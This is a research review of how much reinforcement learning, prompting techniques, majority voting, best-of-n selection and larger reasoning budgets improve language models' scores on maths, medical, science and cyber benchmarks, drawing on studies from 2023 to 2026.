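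*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar position, and Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that RLVR can add combined skills that the base model lacked. Both studies are only indirect evidence about the elicitation gap, because neither rules out raising the accuracy of each step by other means. For example, a program could split a problem into single operations, sample several answers to each, and keep the most common one. This would address the same weakness without changing the weights, at least when the most common answer to each step was correct.

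Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some of the single operations they had already mastered, though this mostly did not happen with the Qwen models. Such losses are another way pass@k can fall at large k even as the average score rises.

### Trying to match the trained model without training

If the base model already has the ability, it should be possible to get the trained model's scores from it without further training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried this with a method called power sampling. A base model assigns a probability to every possible response. Power sampling raises each probability to a power, such as 4, and draws responses in proportion to the results, so likely responses become much more likely.

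Power sampling differs from choosing likely tokens one at a time. Suppose a model begins with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. "A" has six equally likely continuations, so each full response starting with "A" has a probability of 10%. "B" has only one continuation, so that response has a probability of 40%. Sharpening the first token alone to the fourth power picks "A" about 84% of the time. Sharpening whole responses picks "B" about 98% of the time, because 0.4^4 is far larger than six times 0.1^4. Power sampling can therefore favour an opening that leads to one high-probability solution over one that leads to many low-probability solutions. Nobody can list every response, so the method repeatedly rewrites parts of a draft and accepts or rejects each change according to how probable the new version is.

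Karan and Du reported that power sampling scored close to GRPO on MATH-500. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had less success with the method in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. Power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base's MATH-500 score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. Across three pairs of base and trained models, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from training.

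Power sampling, which makes the base model's likeliest responses more common, brought no consistent gain on the hard problems of AIME. Over the 120 problems from 2022 to 2025, the results for Qwen3-4B-Base work out at about 10.9% for power sampling, 9.9% for ordinary sampling and 11.7% for greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest next token and takes far less compute than power sampling. The share of responses with no final answer also rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Zhang and colleagues limited responses to 8,192 tokens and tested only one configuration, so a better version of the method might do more.

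*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) gives a different account. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, a base model can already backtrack and check its work, and training mainly teaches it when to do so.

Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026), in *NeuReasoner*, used prompts instead of a new way of sampling. They worked with Qwen3 models, which have a trained "thinking" mode that can be turned off. With it off, one copy of the model chooses two specialised prompts from a fixed list at each step (one might break the question into parts, another might check a proposed answer). It runs them as separate calls to the same model and reads the results before choosing the next step. On the 32-billion-parameter model, this matched or beat thinking mode on three maths benchmarks and scored 87.6% on a programming benchmark, against 88.9%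 in thinking mode.

It also did well on several tasks from cognitive psychology, including estimating probabilities and learning from rewards. It did worse than thinking mode on two tasks about risk and uncertainty: choosing between slot machines whose payouts drift over time, and deciding how far to inflate a balloon that might burst.

These results are weaker evidence about base models than they seem, because Javadov and colleagues started from a model that had already been through reasoning training, and turning thinking off does not undo that training. They also let the prompted model run Python code on the maths and programming tests. On the psychology tasks, it used between 11 and 39 calls per decision. Extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain the gains there, because majority voting and repeated revision with the same number of calls mostly did worse. But Javadov and colleagues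 ran thinking mode at temperature 0 (no randomness) on these tasks, although they used 0.6 for maths, as Qwen's developers recommend. The thinking scores on the psychology tasks may therefore be too low.

### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

Zhang and colleagues went on to ask which of the trained model's choices produce its gain. They applied GRPO directly to Qwen3-4B-Base, with no other fine-tuning, and tested both models on the 120 AIME problems with 16 attempts at each. Training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then changed the base model's output in various ways and measured how much of this 9.32-point gain came back:

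share recovered = (score with the change − 10.00) / (19.32 − 10.00)

One visible difference was that the trained model consistently began with "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model began in many different ways and often went straight into a calculation. So Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to begin with "Alright" and let it write the rest. This raised its score to 13.23%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain from training.

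A single word can do this because a base model continues whatever text it gets, and different openings lead to different kinds of text. *Base Models Can Reason by Taking a Cue from Training Data* (2026), which Zhang and colleagues cite, also found that a short opening taken from the training data, such as "Alright" for Qwen3, recovers much of the trained gain.

Next they ran the two models side by side. At each step, they compared the tokens that the two models ranked most likely given the text so far. If the tokens matched, the base model sampled the next token as usual. If not, they inserted the trained model's token, and the base model continued from there. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the score rose to 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered between 86.5% and 106.6% of the gain across three pairs of models.

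| Change to the base model's output | Pass@1 on 120 AIME problems | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00% | 0% |
| Force the opening "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| Force the opening "Alright, I" | 11.61% | 17% |
| Force "Alright", then use the base model's own likeliest token wherever the models differ | 14.74% | 51% |
| Use the trained model's token wherever the models differ | 18.44% | 90.5% |
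| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.48% | below the starting score |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

These responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so at four percent the trained model chose about 250 tokens in each one, and each choice affects everything after it. The responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's usual 3,248 tokens and almost as long as the trained model's 6,504.

Most of the tokens borrowed from the trained model don't look like reasoning. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About 75% of the replacements changed ordinary words, and only about 2% were opening or pause words such as "Wait". The pauses can matter, though. In one response, the base model had just added up a total and would have moved on, but the trained model inserted "Wait". The response continued with a question about whether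 anything had been counted twice.

The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response and the base model about 0.3 times, but inserting the word into the base model's responses by rule lowered accuracy. A badly placed "Wait" can interrupt reasoning that was going well. When Zhang and colleagues inserted it wherever the base model wrote a section heading straight after a formula, accuracy fell from 10.00% to 4.48%. When they inserted it wherever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens, accuracy was 6.25%, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong.

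The base model's uncertainty about the next token is a very good guide to where the two models' predictions differ most. Ranking positions by this uncertainty puts a strongly differing position above an ordinary one about 95% of the time. But using the base model's most likely token wherever the models differed gave only 14.74%. On these problems, the trained model mostly contributed a better choice of what to write next. This differs somewhat from the view that training only teaches a model when to use its existing habits.

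The mixed procedure also complicates the pass@k argument. At 256 attempts, the base and trained models scored about the same, at 61.64% and 61.40%, but the mixture of the two reached 67.50%. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model might be due to chance. The trained model's own pass@256 may therefore understate the value of its choices, because its responses cover a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues note that this doesn't prove that training created solutions the base model could never have reached.

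### How far a prompt could have gone

The 90.5% figure doesn't measure how much of the gain good prompting could have reached. The procedure needs the trained model at every step, so nobody could have used it before training. A prompt is also fixed before the response begins, so it can't make 250 separate corrections that depend on what the model has just written.

Forcing the first word is much closer to prompting, since anyone who can write the start of a model's response can do it. This evidence suggests that such a simple trick could have reached about a third of the gain. That estimate is rough, because the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs, and a gain of 3.2 points is not far above that noise. The longer opening "Alright, I" also recovered only half as much, although it matches the trained model's opening more closely.

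All the models, including the base model, also received a prompt to reason step by step, the best-known prompt of 2022. The 9.32 points came on top of that prompt's effect, so absorbing it can't explain them. Zhang and colleagues didn't try solved examples or prompts tuned for the task, either of which might have recovered more than the single opening word did.

Their results can also be used to check majority voting, which needs no training and no answer key. Across the four years combined, a vote over 16 answers from the base model gets 20 of the 120 problems right (16.7%), even though at least one of the 16 answers is right on 30% of them. Voting improves on a single base-model answer by about 72% as many points as training does. But the 16 answers use roughly eight times as many tokens as one answer from the trained model, and the vote still scores lower. Voting also helps the trained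 model, which gets 31 problems right (25.8%). The trained model leads by about 9 points with or without voting, so on these problems voting did not substitute for training.

These shares might be quite different for larger models. Zhang and colleagues tested the opening word and the "Wait" rules on a single 4-billion-parameter model, using only competition maths, and their training run added about 9 points on AIME problems. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had a 671-billion-parameter base model, trained for more than 20 times as many steps, and gained 62 points on AIME 2024. A larger base model may have more ability that a prompt can bring out, but a longer training run also gives the model more opportunity to build on its successes.

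## What prompt wording and examples still add to reasoning models

People who want a better answer usually add instructions or solved examples to the request. Since late 2024, researchers have been able to test whether this still helps models that reason by default. An early result came from medical exam questions, because Microsoft had already developed an elaborate prompting method for them.

### Medprompt before and after o1-preview

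Microsoft researchers introduced the method, Medprompt, in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023). They wanted to know whether GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, could beat models specially trained on medicine without any change to its weights. Medprompt has three parts:

1. *Similar examples.* For each exam question, a program searches a bank of solved questions for the closest matches. It does this by turning every question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar numbers. The matches go into the prompt as examples.
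2. *Self-written reasoning.* GPT-4 writes the reasoning for the examples in advance, and the program drops any example where GPT-4's reasoning ends in the wrong answer. GPT-4's explanations were more detailed than those of human experts and worked better as examples.
3. *Voting over shuffled options.* GPT-4 answers each question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins. Models slightly favour options in certain positions, and shuffling cancels some of this out.

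The main test was MedQA, a set of 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models* gives GPT-4's score after each addition:

| Prompt | GPT-4 on MedQA |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 81.7% |
| Random solved examples | 83.9% |
| Random examples with self-written reasoning | 87.3% |
| Similar examples with self-written reasoning | 88.4% |
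| The same, with voting over shuffled options | 90.2% |

The full method cut GPT-4's errors by 46% and produced the first score above 90% on MedQA. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had extra medical training, had scored 86.5%.

A year later, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) reported in *From Medprompt to o1* that o1-preview, an early version of o1, beat GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt on eight of nine tests without any examples in its prompt. On MedQA, o1-preview scored 96.0% and GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt scored 90.2%. On Japan's 2024 medical licensing exam, the scores were 98.2% and 92.7%. The Japanese exam took place after o1-preview's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised the answers. GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt did better only on a set of clinical knowledge questions, by 95.8% to 93.6%.

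These headline scores probably include voting over several answers. Nori and colleagues label them "0 shot", meaning the prompt contained no examples, but Microsoft labels the same comparison "0 shot ensemble". Microsoft also gives lower scores for a single answer, 94.9% on MedQA and 95.6% on the Japanese exam. With one answer per question, o1-preview's lead over Medprompt shrinks from 5.8 points to 4.7 on MedQA and from 5.5 to 2.9 on the Japanese exam.

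GPT-4 Turbo was also ten months older than o1-preview. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison, because OpenAI released the tested version only a month before o1-preview. It scored 84.4% on MedQA with a plain prompt and about 92% with Medprompt, which removed about half of its errors. With a plain prompt and a single answer, o1-preview scored about 95%, making about two-thirds fewer errors than GPT-4o did with a plain prompt. If training had only absorbed the gains from Medprompt, o1-preview should have scored close to 92%. Its higher score is consistent with training having also raised the best performance the model could reach, although OpenAI may have changed more between the two models than the reasoning training.

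### Medprompt's parts on a reasoning model

Nori and colleagues then tried parts of Medprompt on o1-preview itself. They also wrote a "tailored" prompt, which described the exam in more detail and asked the model to think deeply. The table shows the change in score with each technique, in percentage points, compared with a plain prompt. The averages in the last row give each test equal weight.

| Test | Plain prompt | Five similar examples | Tailored prompt | Vote over 15 answers |
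|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 94.9% | −2.2 | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| Japanese licensing exam | 95.6% | +0.6 | +1.6 | +1.5 |
| MedMCQA (medical questions) | 81.4% | +1.2 | +0.9 | +2.0 |
| MMLU (medical subjects only) | 94.6% | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| US exam, sample questions | 94.0% | −0.3 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| US exam, self-assessment | 91.8% | −0.6 | +0.4 | +1.3 |
| Average change | | −0.2 | +0.6 | +1.4 |

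Similar examples hurt o1-preview most on MedQA, the test for which Medprompt was best known, where they raised its error rate by 43%, from 5.1% to 7.3%. On the other tests, scores rose or fell only slightly. The 0.6-point gain on the Japanese exam is fewer than two of its 275 questions. Microsoft's summary reports an average drop of 0.5 points, but that average appears to leave out MedMCQA, where similar examples helped most.

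Nori and colleagues suggest that several similar examples may have confused the model. In a guide they cite, OpenAI warns that too much retrieved text can make answers worse and advises against asking o1 for a chain of thought. DeepSeek reported in its R1 paper that solved examples consistently lowered the model's performance, and recommended that users simply describe the problem and the format they want.

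The test with examples repeated only part of Medprompt. The prompt introduced its examples as questions "with answers", so they apparently lacked the model-written reasoning that had helped GPT-4 more than the examples alone did. MedQA may also have left little room for any prompt to improve the score. Some of its questions have wrong or ambiguous answer keys, so Nori and colleagues think o1-preview may already have been close to the highest achievable score.

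Voting helped o1-preview on every test, removing about 10% to 35% of the errors. The effect of voting therefore seems to have changed less from earlier models to o1-preview than the effect of examples did.

Nori and colleagues also tried to control how long o1-preview reasoned. In one prompt, they described an emergency and asked for an answer as quickly as possible. In another, they asked the model to take as much time as it needed and added, "I will be very sad if you answer quickly and get it wrong." With the slow prompt, the model reasoned more and scored about 0.6 points higher than with the fast one, averaged over five tests, which they describe as a meaningful improvement. But the slow prompt beat the plain prompt by only about 0.2 points on the same tests, so most of the difference came from the fast prompt lowering the score. By default, o1-preview already reasoned for about as long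 as was useful on these questions.

o1-preview worked with a plain prompt but cost more to run than GPT-4o with Medprompt. Running all of MedQA cost about $50 for GPT-4o with Medprompt (92%) and about $500 for o1-preview with a vote over five answers (96%). A single pass with o1-preview cost roughly $100, compared with roughly $200 for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. Reasoning training had therefore made Medprompt obsolete on both accuracy and cost for GPT-4 Turbo, but not for the cheaper GPT-4o.

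### Asking a reasoning model to think step by step

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton School tested the best-known prompt sentence from 2022, "Think step by step", on its own. They gave models the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond with either that sentence or an instruction to answer directly "without any explanation or thinking". They asked every question 25 times with each instruction because a model's answer can vary between attempts.

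| Model | Reasoning model? | Change in average accuracy from "Think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | +13.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | +11.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | +4.4% (not statistically significant) |
| o4-mini | Yes | +3.1% |
| o3-mini | Yes | +2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | −3.3% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two more models without reasoning training, had gains between those of GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the three reasoning models, the average change was less than 1%, and the step-by-step instruction made responses take 20% to 80% (about 10 to 20 seconds) longer. For the other models, it added 5 to 15 seconds, which was sometimes seven times as long as a direct answer took.

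Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that a model got right in all 25 trials. On this measure, the step-by-step instruction lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by 17.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 13.1%, but raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 10.1%. A model that writes out its steps may solve some hard questions more often but also make occasional mistakes on easy ones. Someone who needs the same right answer every time could therefore be worse off even when average accuracy rises.

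Preet and colleagues covered far more ground with ReasonLab, which ran each technique on about 4,300 questions. Their plain prompt asks for the letter of the answer and nothing else. Five of the other prompts ask for reasoning in some form:

- thinking step by step
- thinking step by step as a reliability engineer
- reasoning inductively
- making a plan first
- inventing and solving three related questions first

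A sixth technique simply repeats the question. The seventh, called Self-Generate, has the model write a background document and then answer from it.

For models that weren't otherwise asked to reason, each of the five reasoning prompts raised scores by about four points, so the wording hardly mattered. Repeating the question, which lengthened the prompt without asking for reasoning, lowered the average by about one point, so a longer prompt alone can't explain the gains.

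The plain prompt had the highest average, 70.84%, on the four configurations with reasoning switched on. Six of the techniques averaged 0.14 to 0.51 points lower, which could easily be chance. Self-Generate averaged 2.95 points lower and scored below the plain prompt in 29 of 40 pairings of model and benchmark. Preet and colleagues think this happens because a background document can contain mistakes, which the model then relies on.

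A result this close to zero doesn't rule out a small benefit. For the standard step-by-step prompt, the published significance test implies that a true average gain above about 0.8 points is unlikely on these models and questions. By comparison, turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's score by 12.74 points.

But all four configurations used open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), two each from OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3 families. Preet and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude and Gemini with little more than the plain prompt, because they could not hold those models' settings fixed across techniques. They also used the published wording of each technique without adapting it to the model or subject. The prompt about related questions kept a phrase about sensors and "failure modes" even on medical and maths questions, so an adapted version might have worked better.

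### What the plain prompt allows

In both comparisons, the plain prompt asks for only the answer letter. This lowers the score of a model without reasoning training, because it can't write out any steps, while a reasoning model can still reason before it answers. Some of the contrast between the two kinds of model therefore comes from the plain prompt rather than from the instruction to reason.

Most users don't forbid a model from explaining its answer. When Meincke and colleagues left out both the instruction and the required answer format, many models wrote some reasoning anyway, including models with no reasoning training. Asking for reasoning should therefore produce a smaller gain over this default than over a forced direct answer.

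Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, used a less restrictive baseline. They only asked the model to put its final answer after a marker, so it could write anything before that. In June 2024 they tested six models, none of them a reasoning model, on 750 questions they had checked by hand for errors. Adding "Let's think step by step" changed average accuracy by 0%. GPT-4o's responses grew from 531 to 931 characters on average, but its accuracy barely changed.

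This suggests that models absorbed part of the gains from prompting before o1, during instruction training, whose data often includes worked explanations. By mid-2024, many models explained their steps without being asked, so prompting them to do so added little.

That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5, which often did not reason unless asked, showed no significant gain either. The choice of questions also matters, because most of the five benchmarks test commonsense, science or quick judgement rather than long calculations, and Kojima and colleagues found no gain on commonsense questions even in 2022. The largest average gain, 2.78 points, came on NumGLUE, a set of arithmetic problems, but it was not statistically significant.

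Each benchmark had only 150 questions, so the results for individual models are very noisy. The step-by-step sentence raised Llama 3 70B's score by 8.67 points on one benchmark and lowered it by 11.33 on another. Vaugrante and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and benchmark, and at the usual threshold chance alone would produce one or two "significant" differences.

Some early claims for prompting were also inflated. One team reported that emotional phrases such as "This is very important to my career" produced a 115% relative improvement in performance. Vaugrante and colleagues point out that this figure came from the best of eleven phrases on each task. When they averaged over all the phrases, the improvement on the same tasks was 4.42%. Testing many prompts and reporting the best score on the same questions will produce an apparent elicitation gap even if the scores differ only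 by chance, so the winning prompt needs a second test on new questions.

Scoring mistakes can have even larger effects. ReasonLab's prompt about related questions leads the model to answer each practice question as well as the real one. Preet and colleagues found that models without reasoning scored 52.96% when the scoring program read the last answer and 22.50% when it read the first. Reading the first would have made their best technique look like their worst, a difference about seven times as large as any gain from prompting.

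Solved examples also became less useful before reasoning models arrived, at least for OpenAI's models. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer models on 195 Python programming tasks. Including two examples in the prompt increased the number of tasks GPT-3.5 Turbo solved from about 82 to 90, but increased GPT-4o's total only from about 83 to 85. Asking for step-by-step reasoning slightly lowered both models' results.

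Alibaba's Qwen models showed the opposite trend. Examples lowered the older Qwen2's result from 72 tasks to 68 but raised Qwen2.5's from about 73 to 74. None of these is a reasoning model, so reasoning training can't explain either trend. The differences are also only a few tasks each. Rudyk and colleagues interpret the OpenAI results as a sign that newer models have internalised what prompts used to provide, but they didn't test why the results changed.

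### Detailed rules can help one model and harm another

Simple instructions to reason may have little effect on a model that is already reasoning. More detailed rules can change how it reasons, for better or worse.

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, wrote a prompt called Sculpting for the maths word problems of GSM8K. In it, Khan told the model to act as "a pure mathematical reasoning engine", use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and leave common sense aside. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests won't come. She invites 16 people and each bag costs $2, so she needs 12 bags, which cost $24. GPT-4o got this right with Sculpting, but with an ordinary step-by-step prompt it subtracted the absent guests twice and answered $18.

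| Model | Problems | Step-by-step prompt | Sculpting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 96.36% | 94.00% |

Khan calls this reversal the "Prompting Inversion". He argues that the rules kept GPT-4o from misapplying common sense but made GPT-5 read problems too literally. The GPT-5 result rests on more data. Sculpting led to about 79 wrong answers, compared with 48 for the step-by-step prompt.

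The evidence for the GPT-4o half of the reversal is weak, because the two prompts differed on only four problems. Two equally good prompts would produce a split at least that one-sided about one time in eight. The scoring may also have favoured Sculpting, since the program first searched for the words "Final Answer:", which only the Sculpting prompt required. For the other prompts, it often used the last number in the response instead. Which model Khan tested as GPT-5 is also unclear, because the version name he gives includes a date ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

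A structured prompt may occasionally help a reasoning model. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, and GPT-4.1-mini, which has no built-in reasoning, on eight economics questions about sellers who choose locations and prices. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 10. GPT-5-mini's average rose by 0.31 points and GPT-4.1-mini's fell by 0.40 when the prompt asked them to state the relevant principles, make predictions from them and only then decide. When the prompt instead asked them to commit to a framework at the start, GPT-5-mini's average fell by 0.63 and GPT-4.1-mini's rose by 0.21.

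Singh shows a statistically significant difference in how the two models responded to the same prompts. It is less certain that the prompt helped GPT-5-mini at all. Its score rose on six of the eight questions, but a standard test on the eight published differences gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the gain could be due to chance.

The harm was clearer. When the prompt asked GPT-5-mini to argue against its own conclusions and then defend or revise them, its average score fell by 1.47 points, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4.1-mini. A bad prompt can evidently still hurt a reasoning model more than these good prompts helped it. This matters to evaluators because an elaborate prompt inherited from an older model may be lowering the new model's score.

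### Prompts that supply missing information

Almost all of these prompts are meant to change how the model thinks, not to give it information it needs about the task. Exam questions leave little to add, because each one already contains everything needed to answer it except general knowledge and reasoning. Five example questions also give the model very little information that helps with the next one. Medical exams are therefore too narrow a basis for Nori and colleagues' conclusion that examples are not an effective way to steer reasoning models.

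Programming tasks show the difference better, because the right code depends on the project around it. Rudyk and colleagues built on a study by Khojah and colleagues (2025), which tested several additions to programming prompts on GPT-4o and other models without reasoning training. Two of them, solved examples and the function's signature, clearly affected whether the code worked. The signature states what inputs the function must accept, which a model can't reliably work out by reasoning when the function has to fit someone else's program. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or telling the model to act as a software developer had no statistically significant effect.

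The same should be true of a reasoning model. Suppose one fails 30 of 100 tasks in a company's accounting system, 20 because nobody told it that the system records refunds as negative sales and 10 because it reasoned badly. Adding "Think step by step" to the prompt might fix none of these failures, while adding one sentence about refunds could fix 20 and raise the score from 70% to 90%. That difference would count as an elicitation gap, but reasoning training on maths and code could not have closed it, because the missing fact is specific to one company.

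A program can also search for such sentences. In *automatic prompt optimisation*, the program runs the model on sample tasks, scores the results, has a language model propose changes to the prompt, and keeps the changes that work. Two methods from 2025 do more than try different phrasings. GEPA has a language model study records of earlier attempts and rewrite the instructions. Agentic Context Engineering collects strategies and lessons from past tasks and adds them to the prompt for later ones.

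An optimised prompt can therefore contain a better way of asking for reasoning, which the Wharton and ReasonLab results suggest is worth little to a reasoning model. It may also contain what the program learned from the sample tasks, such as the format a checker expects or a mistake the model keeps making. To separate the two, a researcher could test a reasoning model on new tasks, first with the optimised prompt and then with the task-specific facts removed. If the gain disappeared along with the facts, it came from that information rather than from a better way of asking for reasoning.

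The experiments with medical exams, GPQA Diamond and ReasonLab used prompts that people wrote in advance, so they don't show how much an optimised prompt could add. They do suggest that a general phrase anyone could have typed in 2022 is unlikely to change a reasoning model's score on a self-contained question by much. An optimised prompt takes more work to find, because the program that searches for it needs sample tasks and a way to score the results. Once the prompt is found, though, the model's developer can distil it into the next model's weights.

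## What more samples and longer reasoning still add

Unlike an optimised prompt, which costs little to reuse, extra computation costs money on every question, but it needs no sample tasks or careful wording. With a reasoning model, a user can switch reasoning on, allow a longer chain of thought, or run the model many times and choose among the answers. How much each option helps depends heavily on the task, especially its length.

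### Switching reasoning on and raising the limit

In ReasonLab, the multiple-choice comparison of prompting techniques, Preet and colleagues also tested models with reasoning off and with limits of 1,024 and 8,192 reasoning tokens. These runs all used the plain prompt that asks only for the answer letter.

| Model | Reasoning off | Up to 1,024 tokens | Up to 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.20% | 73.37% | 73.94% |
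| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.11% | 68.11% | 70.22% |
| GPT-5 | no clean test | 72.54% | 73.02% |

Going from no reasoning to the larger limit added 12.74 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4. Preet and colleagues confirmed from the logs that neither model produced any reasoning tokens with reasoning off. GPT-5 failed this check because it still reasoned on 18.2% of the questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off.

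Raising the token limit eightfold added much less, between 0.48 and 2.10 points across the four models, mainly because the models left most of the available tokens unused. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, they used between 590 and 1,611 per question on average, or 7% to 20% of the limit.

Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1,611 tokens under the larger limit, so the smaller limit of 1,024 must have been too low for at least some questions. That fits with its gain of 2.02 points, one of the two largest.

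Preet and colleagues conclude that switching reasoning on matters far more than the size of the budget. This is true of GPT-5.4, which got 12.17 points of its 12.74-point gain from the smaller budget, but not of Claude Sonnet 4. With the smaller budget, Claude Sonnet 4 used 406 tokens per question and scored exactly the same as with reasoning off, so its whole gain came from raising the budget to 8,192 tokens.

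GPT-5.4 still performs much worse with reasoning off. Training taught the model to reason before answering, but much of the benefit appears only when it writes the reasoning out. If a company turns reasoning off to save money or time, it accepts errors that reasoning would have reduced by about a third. Some of the 12.74-point gap may come from the plain prompt, which leaves no room for written steps in the answer. Preet and colleagues didn't test whether "think step by step" would recover part of that loss, although similar prompts added about four points to other models without reasoning.

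Nobody knows why the gain from the same switch was six times as large on GPT-5.4 as on Claude Sonnet 4. Preet and colleagues suggest that some models may do more of the work internally when answering directly, but they recorded only token counts and final answers, which aren't enough to tell whether that explanation is right.

### Choosing among many answers

Majority voting helps only on questions where the model's most common answer is right. Suppose a model gets one question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and makes the same mistake each time it gets a question wrong. A vote over 15 answers gets the easier question right 79% of the time but the harder one only 21% of the time, so the average across the two stays at 50%. As the number of votes grows, the score levels off at the share of questions where the most common answer is right.

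Voting may help less when wrong answers have few options to spread over. It added less than a point to o1's score on GPQA Diamond, where each question has only three wrong options. On AIME, where wrong answers can scatter over hundreds of numbers, voting removed 40% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's remaining errors.

*Best-of-n* draws n answers and uses a checker to pick one. The checker might be a set of program tests, a formal proof verifier or another neural network that rates answers. With a perfect checker, the score equals pass@n, so one right answer among the n is enough. An imperfect checker can remove most of this advantage. Suppose a model is right 1% of the time and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 9 right ones and about 50 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about 15% of the time. Drawing more answers doesn't change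 that proportion. If the checker accepted only one in a thousand wrong answers, an accepted answer would be right about 90% of the time.

On the 2024 AIME, voting over 64 answers raised o1's score from 74% with a single answer to 83%. Using a learned scoring function to pick the best of 1,000 answers raised it to 93%, removing about 73% of the single-answer errors. The comparison slightly favors the scoring function, which had about 16 times as many answers to choose from as the vote did. Still, when OpenAI announced o1, choosing among many answers could add 19 points to its score on the kind of problem its training had targeted.

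### Modes that run several attempts at once

Developers now sell this kind of computation as a setting. The model works on several lines of reasoning in parallel, and the user sees one final answer. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.5* describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with parallel computation added. Google offers a similar mode for Gemini called Deep Think. The "ultra" setting of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, coordinates four agents (copies of the model that can use tools) working in parallel. This coordination makes the setting partly a scaffold as well as a way of running more attempts.

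The table compares each model's ordinary and high-compute modes, using scores from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026).

| Model and mode | Benchmark | Ordinary mode | High-compute mode | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Pro | BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 84.4% | 90.1% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5, Pro | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 (advanced maths) | 51.7% | 52.4% | 1% |
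| GPT-5.5, Pro | FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level maths) | 35.4% | 39.6% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5, Pro | GDPval (professional work in 44 occupations) | 84.9% | 82.3% | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ultra | BrowseComp | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ultra | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.8% | 91.9% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ultra | SEC-Bench Pro (software security) | 71.2% | 74.3% | 11% |

The gains from these modes are mostly a few points, far below the 19 points that o1 gained from 1,000 ranked answers. But the modes probably use far fewer than 1,000 attempts, and the ordinary mode already includes long reasoning. On BrowseComp, Pro mode removed more than a third of GPT-5.5's errors. Choosing among attempts should work well on this task because an obscure fact is hard to find but fairly easy to confirm once found.

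GDPval compares a model's documents and other work products with those of professionals, and no program can reliably check which of two reports is better. The lower score in Pro mode may reflect this difficulty, or it may be noise. GPT-5.4 had a similar drop in Pro mode, from 83.0% to 82.0%, so extra attempts don't seem to help much on this test.

The FrontierMath comparison is weak evidence because OpenAI published those scores in April 2026, before Epoch AI corrected errors in the benchmark. OpenAI's July table lists GPT-5.5 at 72.5% on the revised Tier 4, about twice the April figure. Many of the problems that Pro mode failed to solve in April may therefore have had wrong answer keys, in which case more computation would not have helped.

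All these figures come from OpenAI, which sells the models, and Pro mode costs six times as much per token as the ordinary mode. OpenAI had also already found this gap and was selling the extra performance at launch, so it isn't an overhang in the sense of something left for others to discover.

### Longer runs on longer tasks

Even with the larger limit, the models in ReasonLab averaged no more than about 1,600 reasoning tokens per question. A security test in which a model has to explore a computer system, try things and recover from its mistakes can take tens of millions of tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such tests and records how many tokens a model uses before it succeeds.

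AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. In the actual tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

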